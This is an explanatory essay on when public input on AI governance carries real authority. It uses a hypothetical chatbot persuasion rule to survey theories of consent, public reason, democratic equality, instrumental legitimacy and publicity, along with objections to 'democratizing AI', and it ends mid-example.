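# Legitimacy and representation in the democratic control of AI: when public input counts as authority

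## What does it mean for the public to have authority over AI?

Democratic control of artificial intelligence is the idea that the public should help decide how companies and governments build AI systems and what those systems may do. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, once a single company's chatbot could reach hundreds of millions of people under rules the company wrote itself. Several developers have since asked members of the public for their views. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among those that have experimented with this. But asking people for their views doesn't give them the right to decide, and much of the debate in this field is about what would give public input authority. The debate draws on long-standing questions in political philosophy about when some people may rightfully decide for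 others, and on old disputes over when a small group may speak for a large one.

### A company asks 1,000 people

Suppose a company whose chatbot has several hundred million users must decide how far the model may go in trying to change their minds. When a user writes that vaccines cause autism, the model could let the remark pass, correct it, or keep arguing until the user gives in. When a user mentions that she doesn't plan to vote, there is no factual error to correct, but the company still has to decide how the model should respond. The company asks 1,000 randomly chosen people, and 620 of them pick the same rule: the model may correct factual mistakes, but it may argue for a moral or political view only when the user asks it to.

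The case is fictional but realistic. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In early 2025 OpenAI narrowed this, writing in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". By October, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also included a promise not to allow its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI chose the wording each time. The number 1,000 also has a precedent. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, from the trade outlet Maginative, reported that OpenAI had asked about that many people to review its models' behaviour and its proposed rules, and had changed some of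 the rules afterwards.

Suppose the company's executives think the 620 are wrong. If the exercise was a consultation, meaning that the company collected people's views but stayed free to ignore them, the executives can adopt a different rule. If the 1,000 had authority, the company has to put their rule into the model anyway.

Philosophers draw the same line between theoretical and practical authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, while a directive from a practical authority, such as a speed limit, gives people a reason to do something. Most theorists hold that this reason to act comes from who issued the directive and whether they did so in the proper form, and doesn't depend on what the directive requires. A limit of 55 miles per hour therefore binds even a driver who is sure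 that 65 would be safe. If the executives think they know better, they can discount the opinion of a panel they have only consulted, as they could a doctor's, but they are not free to discount the decision of a panel with authority.

The 1,000 would have the same authority as the legislature only if four conditions held. First, the company would have to be unable to overrule them, either because of a law or because it had made a commitment it could not drop if it disliked the answer. Second, whoever handed them the decision must have had the right to do so. Third, they would need a claim to speak for the millions whom nobody asked, including, perhaps, people who have never used the chatbot but who live and vote among those it persuades. Fourth, they must have decided whether the model may campaign, not just whether its phrasing should be friendly or formal. People who work on the subject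 disagree about all four conditions, and some doubt that a company's decision of this kind needs the public's authority at all.

### Where the decisions fall

Choices made long before and after a rule about persuasion is written also affect how persuasive the model turns out to be. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies the points in the development of a machine-learning system at which the people it affects could have a say. The table lists these points and applies each to the persuasion case.

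| Decision point | What someone has to decide | In the persuasion case |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Whether to build or deploy an AI system for this purpose at all | Whether to offer the chatbot to political campaigns |
| Data | What material the model learns from, and how to collect it | Whether to include sales scripts and records of successful fundraising calls |
| Labelling | Which labels to attach to the data, who attaches them, and what to do when labellers disagree | Whether a warm but one-sided reply counts as "helpful" or "manipulative" |
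| Architecture | What kind of model to build | Whether outsiders will be able to trace why the model pressed a point |
| Training objectives | What the training process rewards | Whether a reply scores well for informing users or for winning them over |
| Alignment | Which values and principles further training should instil | Whether to adopt the rule that the 620 chose |
| Release | Which tests the model must pass, and whether it has passed them | How far users' opinions may shift in a trial before the company holds the model back |
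| Behaviour after release | Which outside sources the model draws on, and which principles limit its replies | Whether a business customer may instruct the model to promote a cause |

The sequence is a simplification, since developers go back and forth between the stages and some systems skip a few of them. Some points also suit a public vote better than others. Bachmann and colleagues concede that the technical details of architecture are usually too specialised for one, although the public may well care about properties that architecture affects, such as how far anyone can explain the model's behaviour or how much energy it uses. They still argue that meaningful collective control requires attention to all of the points, and the example supports them. If the company has already trained its model to win arguments, the 1,000 people who arrive at the alignment stage are writing a rule that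 conflicts with the rest of the training.

The question in the first row is the hardest to put to a panel that a company has convened, because a company that asks how its model should persuade people has already decided on its own to build one. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls this the most important question of all. In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he asks on what basis AI labs consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology.

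For now, a small number of people inside companies make most of these choices. Crowd workers may attach the labels, but the developer usually writes their instructions. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any OpenAI employee may comment on the rules or propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. Public feedback is one of the things they consider. Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which calls itself "the final authority on our vision for Claude". Askell, an Anthropic employee, wrote most of it. Rozenshtein's *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026) describes the constitution's order of precedence as Anthropic first, then the businesses that build on the model, then the people who use it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critical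 essay in the California Law Review Online, says that "Anthropic decides" and argues that legislatures and democratic publics should decide instead.

Both companies use "authority" to mean something narrower than a moral right. OpenAI's "levels of authority" rank the instructions a model receives, so a user can override a default about tone but not a rule that OpenAI has placed at the top level. This ranking determines which instruction the model follows when instructions conflict, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was entitled to rank its own rules first.

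Governments set limits from outside and can forbid particular uses. But in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials in the United States make the high-stakes decisions in private meetings, with no political accountability. Ovadya and colleagues use the term "unilateral authority" for a body that can decide a matter without anyone else's approval, and the company in the example starts out as one.

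### The basic terms

The company plainly has *power*, which *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) defines as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect others' interests. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes shaping what people believe and want as one of the main ways to exercise power, and the effect on each person can be tiny. Lazar imagines someone who can shift every voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent. This person has very little power over any one voter but possibly a great deal over the election. The company in the example has this kind of power over its users whichever rule it picks.

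*Authority* is the right to make a decision that binds the others concerned. A body can have power without authority. The company clearly can overrule the 1,000, but whether it has the right to is an open question.

*Authorisation* is the act or procedure by which someone gains the right to decide. Elections are the familiar case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* notes that some theorists look to lotteries. The company might authorise the 1,000 by signing a contract before the draw that obliges it to adopt whatever rule the panel chooses, but not by sending them a letter inviting them to share their thoughts.

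Power has *legitimacy*, in the normative sense, when its holder is morally entitled to use it. If the panel's rule is legitimate in this sense, the company does not wrong users by applying it to them, even if they voted against it or never heard of it. Philosophers disagree about where this entitlement comes from. The usual candidates include consent, reasons that everyone could accept, and democratic procedure.

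*Perceived legitimacy* is the public's belief that someone holds a power rightfully. The sociologist Max Weber made this the central sense of the word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls it the descriptive concept. The belief can be mistaken. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which were all seen as upstanding companies until their misconduct became public. They add that AI makes such mistakes more likely, partly because automated decisions look objective and partly because companies keep the systems proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect them. Suppose a survey finds that 80 per cent of the chatbot's users call the panel fair, but they are unaware that the company drew all 1,000 members from its paying subscribers. The panel's rule then has high perceived legitimacy, but the survey does not show that the company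 was entitled to impose it.

*Representation* is harder to define. The encyclopedia starts from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's short definition, to "make present again". On this definition, representatives bring people's opinions and interests into a decision that those people do not make themselves. The 1,000 represent the chatbot's several hundred million users if they bring those users' views into the company's decision. They could closely resemble the users in age, income and politics even if no user had authorised them to decide anything.

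The *constituency* is all the people in whose name someone makes a decision. In the example, it might be the chatbot's users, the citizens of the company's home country, or everyone whose elections and family arguments the model could affect. A panel drawn at random from one of these groups would differ from a panel drawn from another. Bachmann and colleagues define stakeholders broadly, as everyone a system affects.

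The *remit* is the question put to a public process, together with the limits on what the process may decide. A panel asked "How far may our model go in changing people's minds?" has a much broader remit than one asked "Which of these three wordings do you prefer?", because a company that offers three wordings has made most of the decision before the panel meets.

### Wider access is a different thing

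Companies often promise to "democratise AI", but they frequently mean something unrelated to public authority over it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, spreading the profits, and sharing the governance, meaning the decisions about the other three. Public authority over AI falls under governance. The paper warns against confusing democratisation with better access, and it gives governance the main role because someone has to handle the trade-offs and risks that arise in use, development and profits.

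These meanings are easy to confuse. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by OpenAI's chief executive, lists "Democratization" first and includes under it both access to AI for everyone and the making of key decisions "via democratic processes". Either can exist without the other. The company in our example could give its chatbot away to every adult and still write the persuasion rule in private, which would greatly widen access while also increasing the company's power over people's opinions. A panel with real authority might reduce access, for instance by barring political campaigns from using the model.

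Publishing the model so that anyone can download and modify it would not give the public authority either. Each person who ran a copy could set a persuasion rule for it, but the people exposed to its arguments would have no more say than before. In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, the philosopher Ting-an Lin uses "democracy washing" to mean applying the label "democratizing" so loosely that it blocks scrutiny of the practices behind it.

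## What entitles anyone to decide for others?

If the company's executives overrule the 620, they will probably say that their own rule is better. They may be right, but Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, holds that this answers only one of three questions about power. The "what" question is about the ends power is used for, such as steering users towards quack cures or away from them. The "how" question is whether the powerful keep within limits, apply known rules consistently and answer for their mistakes. The "who" question is whether they have a right to the power at all. Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the "how" question and "authority" for the "who" question. Most political philosophers, as well as Stone and Mittelstadt, use "legitimacy" for the "who" question.

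Making better decisions than someone else doesn't entitle you to decide for them. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who spends on impulse and likes risky investments. You have an excellent record with money, care about her and would handle her savings by the book, but you still have no right to manage them for her. An action can also be justified when the body taking it has no right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that South Africa's apartheid government, though illegitimate, could justifiably enforce the law against murder, because preventing murder matters so much. Likewise, the executives might do the right thing by blocking a disastrous rule and still have no right to decide.

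Lazar applies the point to Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* he grants that the Board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But he denies that it has authority to govern, because it exists only through Facebook's unilateral decision.

A chatbot doesn't give its users orders, so it may not raise the question of authority at all. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, think coercion is the more pressing worry. A self-driving car that refuses to exceed a speed limit, for example, slows down without commanding its passenger to do so. Lazar responds with a thought experiment about an online society, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have removed every forbidden option. Nobody there can steal or hit anyone, so the place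 needs no laws and no obedience, but its inhabitants can still ask what gives the designers the right to choose which options exist. Lazar concludes that authority is fundamentally a right to govern, meaning to settle, implement and enforce a community's norms. The matching duty is not to resist, and people can have that duty even when nobody has told them to do anything. By this definition, the company governs its users' conversations, although the persuasion rule instructs only the model.

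Philosophers have proposed several grounds for a right to decide for others, and Stone and Mittelstadt expect different grounds to suit different AI systems. The 620 votes mean something different under each ground.

### Permission from each person

The argument from consent starts from the premise that each adult should direct her own life. Another person's power over her conflicts with this unless she granted it, in which case it extends her freedom. Power is therefore legitimate over people who have agreed to it. Their agreement counts only if it is informed, meaning they know enough to make a considered choice, and voluntary, meaning they have a reasonable alternative.

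The chatbot's users all clicked "accept" on its terms of service, but few knew the chatbot had a persuasion rule. On Stone and Mittelstadt's account, informed users would arguably also need to know what data the company trained the model on and how it built the model into its other products. A company can publish much of that, but explaining to everyone how the model works is harder. Stone and Mittelstadt expect that some of the public will never understand such systems well enough to consent meaningfully.

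The more serious problem with consent is whether it is voluntary. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. It doesn't coerce you if you can easily use another assistant or go to the butcher yourself, but it may if it has become the standard way to shop. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people with little money or status have the fewest alternatives, so under a consent standard they are the most likely to live under illegitimate systems. A defender of consent can reply that this is a reason to preserve alternatives, for instance by keeping several chatbots with different persuasion rules on the market. Stone and Mittelstadt accept consent for services that people can reasonably do without and reject it where the stakes are higher.

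On this view, public input counts as *permission*, which only the person concerned can give. The 620 can permit the company to apply the rule to themselves, but they cannot give permission for the other 380, or for a neighbour who has never opened the app but whose local election the rule might tip. More competition between chatbots would not help the neighbour, who isn't a customer of any of them.

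### Reasons that nobody could reasonably reject

John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism*, proposed a test that power can pass without everyone's agreement. His argument, as Stone and Mittelstadt present it, goes roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people who think carefully will go on disagreeing about morality, religion and politics, because the questions are complex and people's experiences differ.
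2. Reasonable people propose only those common rules that they would endorse themselves, and they accept that others may disagree with them without being stupid or wicked.
3. So power is legitimate only if its holder acts under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject.

Anyone defending those essentials has to use public reasons, which draw on common sense, uncontroversial science and shared political values such as free speech and equal rights. A reason that depends on one religion's scripture doesn't qualify. Reuben Binns, who writes on algorithmic accountability, has suggested that this test could also constrain automated decisions. Under that test, the company would have to defend its persuasion rule with reasons that a socialist, a libertarian and a devout Catholic could all accept. One reason that would probably pass is that people should form their own political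 opinions.

Stone and Mittelstadt object that public reasons cannot settle detailed questions. Their example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A false positive keeps someone in jail who would have committed no crime, and a false negative releases someone who goes on to commit one. Everybody wants fewer of both, but past a certain point reducing one kind of error increases the other. Reasonable people disagree about how many extra false positives are worth one fewer false negative, because they differ in their judgments about what jail does to people's jobs, health and families, and about the safety of everyone else.

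The company faces the same kind of trade-off. Its model has to treat "they rushed that vaccine" either as a factual mistake, which the 620 would let it correct, or as an opinion, which they would have it leave alone. The more readily the company makes the model correct people, the more it will lecture them about their opinions, and the fewer falsehoods it will let pass. No public reason settles how to weigh one error against the other. This is consistent with Rawls's view, since he confined the test to constitutional essentials and thought that many if not most political questions fell outside them.

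The best reply is the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that some AI systems have become part of what Rawls called the basic structure of society, because they shape its major institutions. Public reason was made for questions about that structure, and a chatbot that several hundred million people consult, some of them before they vote, is plausibly part of it. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this exception and another for small groups, such as a single profession, whose members share enough beliefs to settle more of their disputes. But Gabriel's argument helps more with the principle than with the trade-off. It gives the company a reason to protect users' freedom to make up their own minds, but it doesn't establish how much more lecturing is acceptable in exchange for fewer falsehoods.

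On Rawls's approach, public input helps to carry out a *test of justification*, which the company could in principle apply without asking anyone. A panel may raise an objection that the executives had missed and would then have to answer. The count of 620 to 380 adds nothing to the justification by itself, because a reason that convinces 620 people may be one that the other 380 can reasonably reject.

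### An equal say

Proof that a persuasion rule was correct would justify imposing it. Nobody can provide that proof, which leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a "justificatory gap". Defenders of democracy try instead to show that the people who live under the rule had a fair part in choosing it.

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) traces much of political morality to a concern not to stand below anyone else. Stone and Mittelstadt adapt his ideas into an argument about automated decisions. The main complaint against power is that some people decide for others who have no comparable power over them. It cannot be that power limits what we can do, because living with other people always does that. If everyone has the same capacity to affect a common decision, nobody stands above anyone else in making it. A common decision is therefore legitimate if the people subject to it had equal influence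 over it.

Thomas Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from disagreement. Everyone's view of the common good leans towards their own interests and experience, often without their noticing. People who impose their view on others therefore treat them as inferiors, and the others can see it. An equal say treats people as equals in a way that all of them can recognise, including those who lose the vote. Viehoff argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that people have a duty to obey some laws because an egalitarian procedure produced them.

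Here, public input can have *authority*. Executives who overrule a properly authorised panel because they know better put themselves above their users, even if they do know better. But the panel gives only 1,000 people a say, out of several hundred million. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss the same problem for elected representatives, and borrow Kolodny's answer that institutions can make representatives beholden to the public. Voters choose them, hold them to the policies they campaigned on, contest their decisions and eventually replace them. Nobody elected the 1,000 panel members, and nobody can vote them out. A lottery instead gives each person an equal chance of a say. Whether that is enough depends on when a few people can stand in for everyone.

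The premise about inferiority can be challenged. *Democracy and Social Equality* argues from a series of cases that political inequality doesn't itself make people socially unequal, although the two may go together in practice. Neighbours and colleagues may treat foreign residents who cannot vote as equals in every other respect. If this is right, the executives' power doesn't by itself make anyone their inferior. Kolodny can answer that he never objected to every inequality of power. He allows for "tempering factors", background conditions that stop a difference in power from amounting to a hierarchy. Being able to walk away is an obvious one. This answer makes his theory more believable but harder to use against a chatbot that people can easily delete, and some critics conclude that decisions about AI need no public authorisation at all.

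Stone and Mittelstadt also address two practical worries. The first is that equal influence may seem unattainable, since rich and educated people have more influence in every real democracy. They reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a procedure can confer some of it by coming reasonably close to equal influence. The second is that the public cannot make technical decisions. They respond with the example of insurance, where legislatures authorise insurers to operate, set capital requirements and forbid discrimination, but leave the insurers to calculate each premium. A public body could likewise decide that a chatbot may not campaign and let engineers work out how to train it.

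### Good results

Richard Arneson (2003), in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that democracy is legitimate, where it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. He agrees that legitimate governments nowadays must, with some qualifications, be democratic, but he denies that an equal say has authority of its own. His premise is that nobody has a basic right to power over other people's lives. A vote is a small share of such power, so it must be justified by what it achieves. If a company's experts reliably produced better persuasion rules than any public process could, taking everything into account, his argument would support letting the experts decide.

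Under Joseph Raz's "service conception", which he revised and defended in *The Problem of Authority*, an authority exists to serve the people under it. It has authority over a particular person, and not necessarily over others, if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgment. A food-safety agency meets this condition for most shoppers, who want to avoid poisoning and cannot test their own tinned fish. Raz also requires that the matter be one where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself.

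Raz's conditions support the company's authority over one part of the chatbot's persuasion rule better than the other. A user has reason to avoid measles whatever she believes about vaccines, and the company's medical reviewers probably know more about measles than she does. She may therefore protect her health better by letting the company decide when the model corrects medical claims. The company might then have authority over that part of the rule, though perhaps not with a user who is an epidemiologist. It has a much weaker case for deciding how the model responds when she mentions that she doesn't plan to vote, because political choices are among those that people have most reason to make for themselves.

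The friend with the bad investments is the obvious counterexample to the view that competence confers a right to rule, which Lazar rejects, citing Arneson. Raz has an answer, because running one's own finances is largely something to do for oneself, even badly. An instrumentalist can add that if a company has a single persuasion rule, somebody's choice will apply to everybody, so it might as well be a good one. These replies weaken the counterexample but don't fully answer it. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test still fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Most people think a vote can bind a citizen who would have chosen better alone, and a test based only on whether she chooses better cannot easily explain that.

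For an instrumentalist, public input is evidence. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish two kinds. It might be evidence of what is good for people, who may know this better than experts do, although their votes don't always serve their interests. Or it might be evidence of the correct answer, which a crowd may be better at finding. The second claim usually rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose that each of n voters independently has probability p of choosing the better of two options. The chance that a majority chooses it is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k above n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If p is 0.52 and n is 1,000, that chance is about 89 per cent, so a group can be fairly reliable even when each member is barely better than a coin toss. If p is 0.48, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

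The theorem also needs the voters' errors to be independent. If the 1,000 all learned about persuasion from the same misleading video, they will make the same errors, and adding more people who watched it won't help. Versions with weaker assumptions exist, but Steingrüber and Baum say that anyone relying on one must show that its assumptions hold in the case at hand. They add that experts can also use the theorem by voting among themselves, and that it assumes a correct answer exists, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about moral truth that led people to propose a vote.

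The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord also defend a method that experts can use to act under that uncertainty. The decision-maker gives each moral view a probability, multiplies that probability by the view's score for each option, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Say the executives are 70 per cent confident in a view that scores political persuasion by the model at +2, and 30 per cent confident in one that scores it at −10. The total is 1.4 − 3 = −1.6, so they should forbid it if forbidding it scores zero, even though they lean towards the view that favours it. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that such a rule might justify experts' choices without a vote. But somebody has to choose the probabilities and scores, and the users can ask who entitled the executives to do that.

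### Fair procedures that tend to get things right

David Estlund thinks that neither fairness nor good results alone can entitle someone to decide for others. If fairness were enough, the company could choose between two persuasion rules by flipping a coin. That would treat users equally, since none of them would influence the outcome, but nobody would think a coin flip had settled how a model should talk about vaccines. If good results were enough, we would have to obey whoever knew best. Estlund asks such people "what makes you boss?", because any claim that one group knows best is open to reasonable dispute, and those who dispute it should not have to live under the group's rule.

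Estlund concludes that a decision has authority when it comes from a procedure that is acceptable to all reasonable points of view and does better than both chance and the other procedures acceptable in the same way. He compares democracy to a jury. A jury that hears the evidence and follows the rules can convict an innocent man, and the jailer should normally still carry out the sentence. The verdict still binds because trials of this kind tend to reach the truth.

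Public input can have authority, but a vote alone does not give it any. Suppose an AI company asks 1,000 people to choose a rule for it. If they hear from doctors, campaigners and people whom a chatbot has misled, and debate the rule over several weekends, their choice could bind the company even if it is mistaken. If they only pick from three wordings in a five-minute online poll, the company treats them equally but gives them little chance of choosing better than a coin toss would.

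A critic can ask why everyone should accept majority rule if nobody has to accept rule by experts, since some people reasonably object to being outvoted by the ignorant. Estlund replies that expert rule ranks some people above others as judges of the common good, while majority rule does not. He also sets a modest standard of correctness, under which much of a procedure's merit lies in avoiding disasters that every reasonable person recognises, such as war, famine and epidemics. This standard is more useful for decisions about vaccines than for the etiquette of arguing about politics, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

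Steingrüber and Baum raise a problem they call bootstrapping, which applies to every procedural view. A democratic procedure needs rules about who votes, who sets the options and how people deliberate, and those rules contain moral assumptions that some of the people affected may reasonably reject. If nobody has justified the procedure, its results are not justified either. They don't consider this argument decisive, but it does mean that a company that designs its own panel has made several contestable decisions before the panel makes any.

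### Being able to tell

Lazar assumes that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation. He adds a *publicity requirement*: reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the people governing them do so legitimately and with authority.

Lazar's main example is a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them in secret, notifies them directly and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. A real constable's order would give you a reason to do it, but neither you nor the stranger can establish that he is one. Lazar says that the stranger has no authority even if the computer did pick him, because part of having authority over people is their knowing, or reasonably believing, that one has it.

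He supports this with a comparison to consent. If you lend a friend your car while you are abroad and tell nobody, your neighbour has good reason to stop your friend from driving off, so you should give your friend the keys or warn the neighbour. Authorisation has to be public for the same reason, and because people cannot withdraw it if they don't know whether it is still in force. A company that announces that "a representative panel" chose its persuasion rule, without publishing the draw or the vote, leaves its users in much the same position as the person told to pick up the litter.

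AI makes publicity harder to achieve for three reasons, which Lazar illustrates with GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. First, OpenAI kept the model's training data and size secret. Second, the system was complex. OpenAI published a technical paper of about 100 pages and a 60-page account of the risks, but these also showed that any given effect might come from the original training, the later fine-tuning or the software around the model. Third, even experts could not explain why models of this kind acquired some of their abilities. The company in the example could adopt the 620's rule word for word and still face this problem. If its model nudges someone towards a political party, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the training failed, a business customer changed the instructions, or the company quietly dropped the rule.

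Lazar thinks citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what data it relies on, whether a trivial change to the input would reverse the result, and which people made the decisions behind it, with a trail of authorisation leading back to the public. He doesn't think they need to understand the mathematics. His example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of debt notices to people on Australian welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied, and people could see this fault without looking inside a neural network. Lazar holds that the powerful owe such explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the individuals concerned. They needn't explain every decision as it happens, but they must be able to do so on demand.

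*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) is less optimistic that today's machine-learning systems can meet the requirement, and suggests that publicity also matters for perceived legitimacy. Abiri (2026) develops the second point in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, arguing that however accurate a system is, people cannot come to believe its authority is rightful unless they can see how it governs them in terms they understand.

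## Do decisions about AI need public authorisation at all?

A supermarket chooses its stock without asking the public, and few people think it needs a special entitlement to do so. The company with the persuasion rule could argue that it is in the same position, because its product is lawful and an elected legislature has already passed the laws it operates under.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defends a view close to this one. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He has five objections:

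1. The demand rests on weak grounds, because AI creates no new need for legitimation.
2. It is redundant, because existing institutions already govern AI.
3. Participation takes a lot of time and money, which leads to injustices.
4. It is morally myopic, meaning that the public will overlook some moral problems and create others.
5. It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to call for it, such as discriminatory hiring software.

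Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executive bodies that already carry out collective decisions, so he is not against democratic control as such. His critics therefore have to show both that some decisions about AI need fresh authorisation and that existing institutions don't already provide it.

### Whether AI creates new power

Himmelreich accepts that power needs democratic legitimation under certain conditions, such as when it is coercive or has a pervasive impact on people's lives. But he argues that AI never has such an impact by itself, because it is always part of an institution, such as a court or a welfare office, that already had the power. On this view, a judge who consults a risk score has the same power as before, and the defendant faces no more coercion.

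Stone and Mittelstadt agree with some of this. An employer who may lawfully hire and fire probably needs no new permission to screen applicants with software, and the same may be true of a lender setting loan terms. But they think Himmelreich is looking for the wrong thing, because legitimacy concerns the relation between someone who decides and someone who has to live with the decision. If automation brings in a new decision-maker, or changes the kind of power an existing one has, that relation is new and needs legitimating, even if total coercion stays the same.

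Their example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over who stays in jail that had previously belonged to the state. The judges' power also changed, because they could now rely on scores from a complex and opaque system.

A critic could answer that courts have always depended on outsiders. The laboratory that tests a blood sample also influences who goes to jail, without any public vote on the laboratory. Stone and Mittelstadt's best response is that Northpointe did more than supply facts, because designing a risk score involves choices that amount to policy, such as which mistakes to tolerate. That is a good reason to treat Northpointe differently from the laboratory, but it means that a new supplier alone doesn't create a need for authorisation. The supplier must also be deciding something that the public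 institution was supposed to decide.

Himmelreich's objection is weakest where AI creates a power that no older institution had. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, point out that social media networks and search engines could not exist without their algorithms, let alone affect so many lives. The same is true of the company in the example. No court or ministry ever had the power to argue in private with several hundred million people, so the company cannot have inherited anyone's authorisation to do it.

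### Being heard and being dominated

In a paper presented at AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society, Wielinga and Buijsman argue that defenders of democratisation rely too heavily on its good results, because their case fails if some other arrangement produces better results. They prefer "relational" arguments, which start from how people ought to treat each other.

One of their arguments draws on psychology. Since the 1970s, researchers have found that people are more satisfied with a decision when they think the process was fair, even if the decision goes against them. People want "voice", a chance to be heard, and "benevolence", a decision-maker who is visibly willing to consider their needs. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People did not think the algorithm was fairer when they were told how it worked,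 but they did when they could try out other divisions and discuss them. Even so, 80 per cent of the groups kept the algorithm's division.

The experiment supports the importance of voice, but Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the result may have arisen because participants discovered they couldn't improve on the algorithm. The findings also don't fully support the conclusion, because the studies measure perceived legitimacy, which a company could raise by listening to people and then doing what it had already planned. Wielinga and Buijsman rule this out by requiring decision-makers to take what they hear seriously. This requirement is sensible, but it needs a moral argument as well as evidence about what people find satisfying.

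Wielinga and Buijsman take the moral argument from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In Young's account, people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable control in return. A search engine shapes what its users can find out, and they have no say in how it ranks the results. Public bodies can dominate people in the same way. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities, where civil servants often introduced algorithms on their own initiative. Residents had elected a council, but this gave them no control over a system the council had never considered.

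This is also part of their reply to the charge of redundancy. Citizens of the European Union can vote for governments that legislate on AI, and the EU has passed an AI Act. But if a law requires AI-generated text to carry a watermark, it doesn't follow that voters have agreed to let companies replace their translators with any system that adds one. The law doesn't cover that decision, so companies will make it.

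The translator example establishes less than Wielinga and Buijsman need. Legislatures leave most things to private choice, and a baker can decide what bread to sell without a law authorising it. The lack of a law about translators matters only if replacing them would amount to domination, so the reply depends on Young's theory. The Dutch case is stronger because a public body was using public power without a decision by elected officials.

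Lin gives another reason to doubt that existing institutions are enough. Research has found that American policy often serves industry and the highest earners more than the working and middle classes, and lawmakers also struggle to keep up with the technology. Himmelreich could reply that these are reasons to improve the institutions, which is what he recommends. Stone and Mittelstadt agree with him here. They want AI to have democratic authorisation, but they would use existing legislatures and regulators to provide it.

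His objection about cost is harder to dismiss. The people whom an unfair system harms most often have the least time, money and freedom to organise, so better-off people may end up controlling a participatory process. Wielinga and Buijsman add that the poor can lose out even when they do take part. A company might invite benefit claimants to comment on a product, use their advice to sell it more smoothly, and give them nothing. They suggest paying participants and concentrating on governance instead of design, since governance requires less expert labour and gives people control over things that matter to them. Some claimants will be too ill to take part at all and will need another form of representation. These measures make participation fairer but also more expensive, which is a reason to be selective about which decisions to use it for.

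The charge that democracy is the wrong remedy for injustice depends on the kind of democracy. On Lin's reading, Himmelreich's argument assumes that democracy mainly means competitive elections and adding up votes. A majority can easily outvote the minority that a hiring algorithm discriminates against, and Wielinga and Buijsman agree that majority voting alone won't protect such groups. Lin thinks small groups of randomly chosen citizens who study and discuss an issue may do better. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Wielinga and Buijsman concede there may be more effective ways to reduce discrimination.

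Equal power is another reason to want public authority, besides reducing discrimination. Stone and Mittelstadt base their case on it, and they say outright that public authority does not guarantee better outcomes.

Philosophers still disagree about what democratising AI means and whether it is desirable. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they call "traps" because they seem plausible at first but turn out to be misconceptions. They accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks but argue against dismissing it prematurely.

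### The assistant that won't buy meat

An AI system might need public authorisation because it coerces people. Steingrüber and Baum ask what would have to be true for this worry to justify letting the public, and not moral experts, choose a system's values. They find that four claims would have to hold:

1. Developers can coerce users through an AI's values.
2. This coercion would be unjustified if nothing further were said for it.
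3. A democratic process can justify it.
4. Experts cannot prevent the unjustified coercion by other means.

Their example of a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat is a useful test of all four. Suppose its developer thinks eating animals is wrong and trained it to refuse for that reason.

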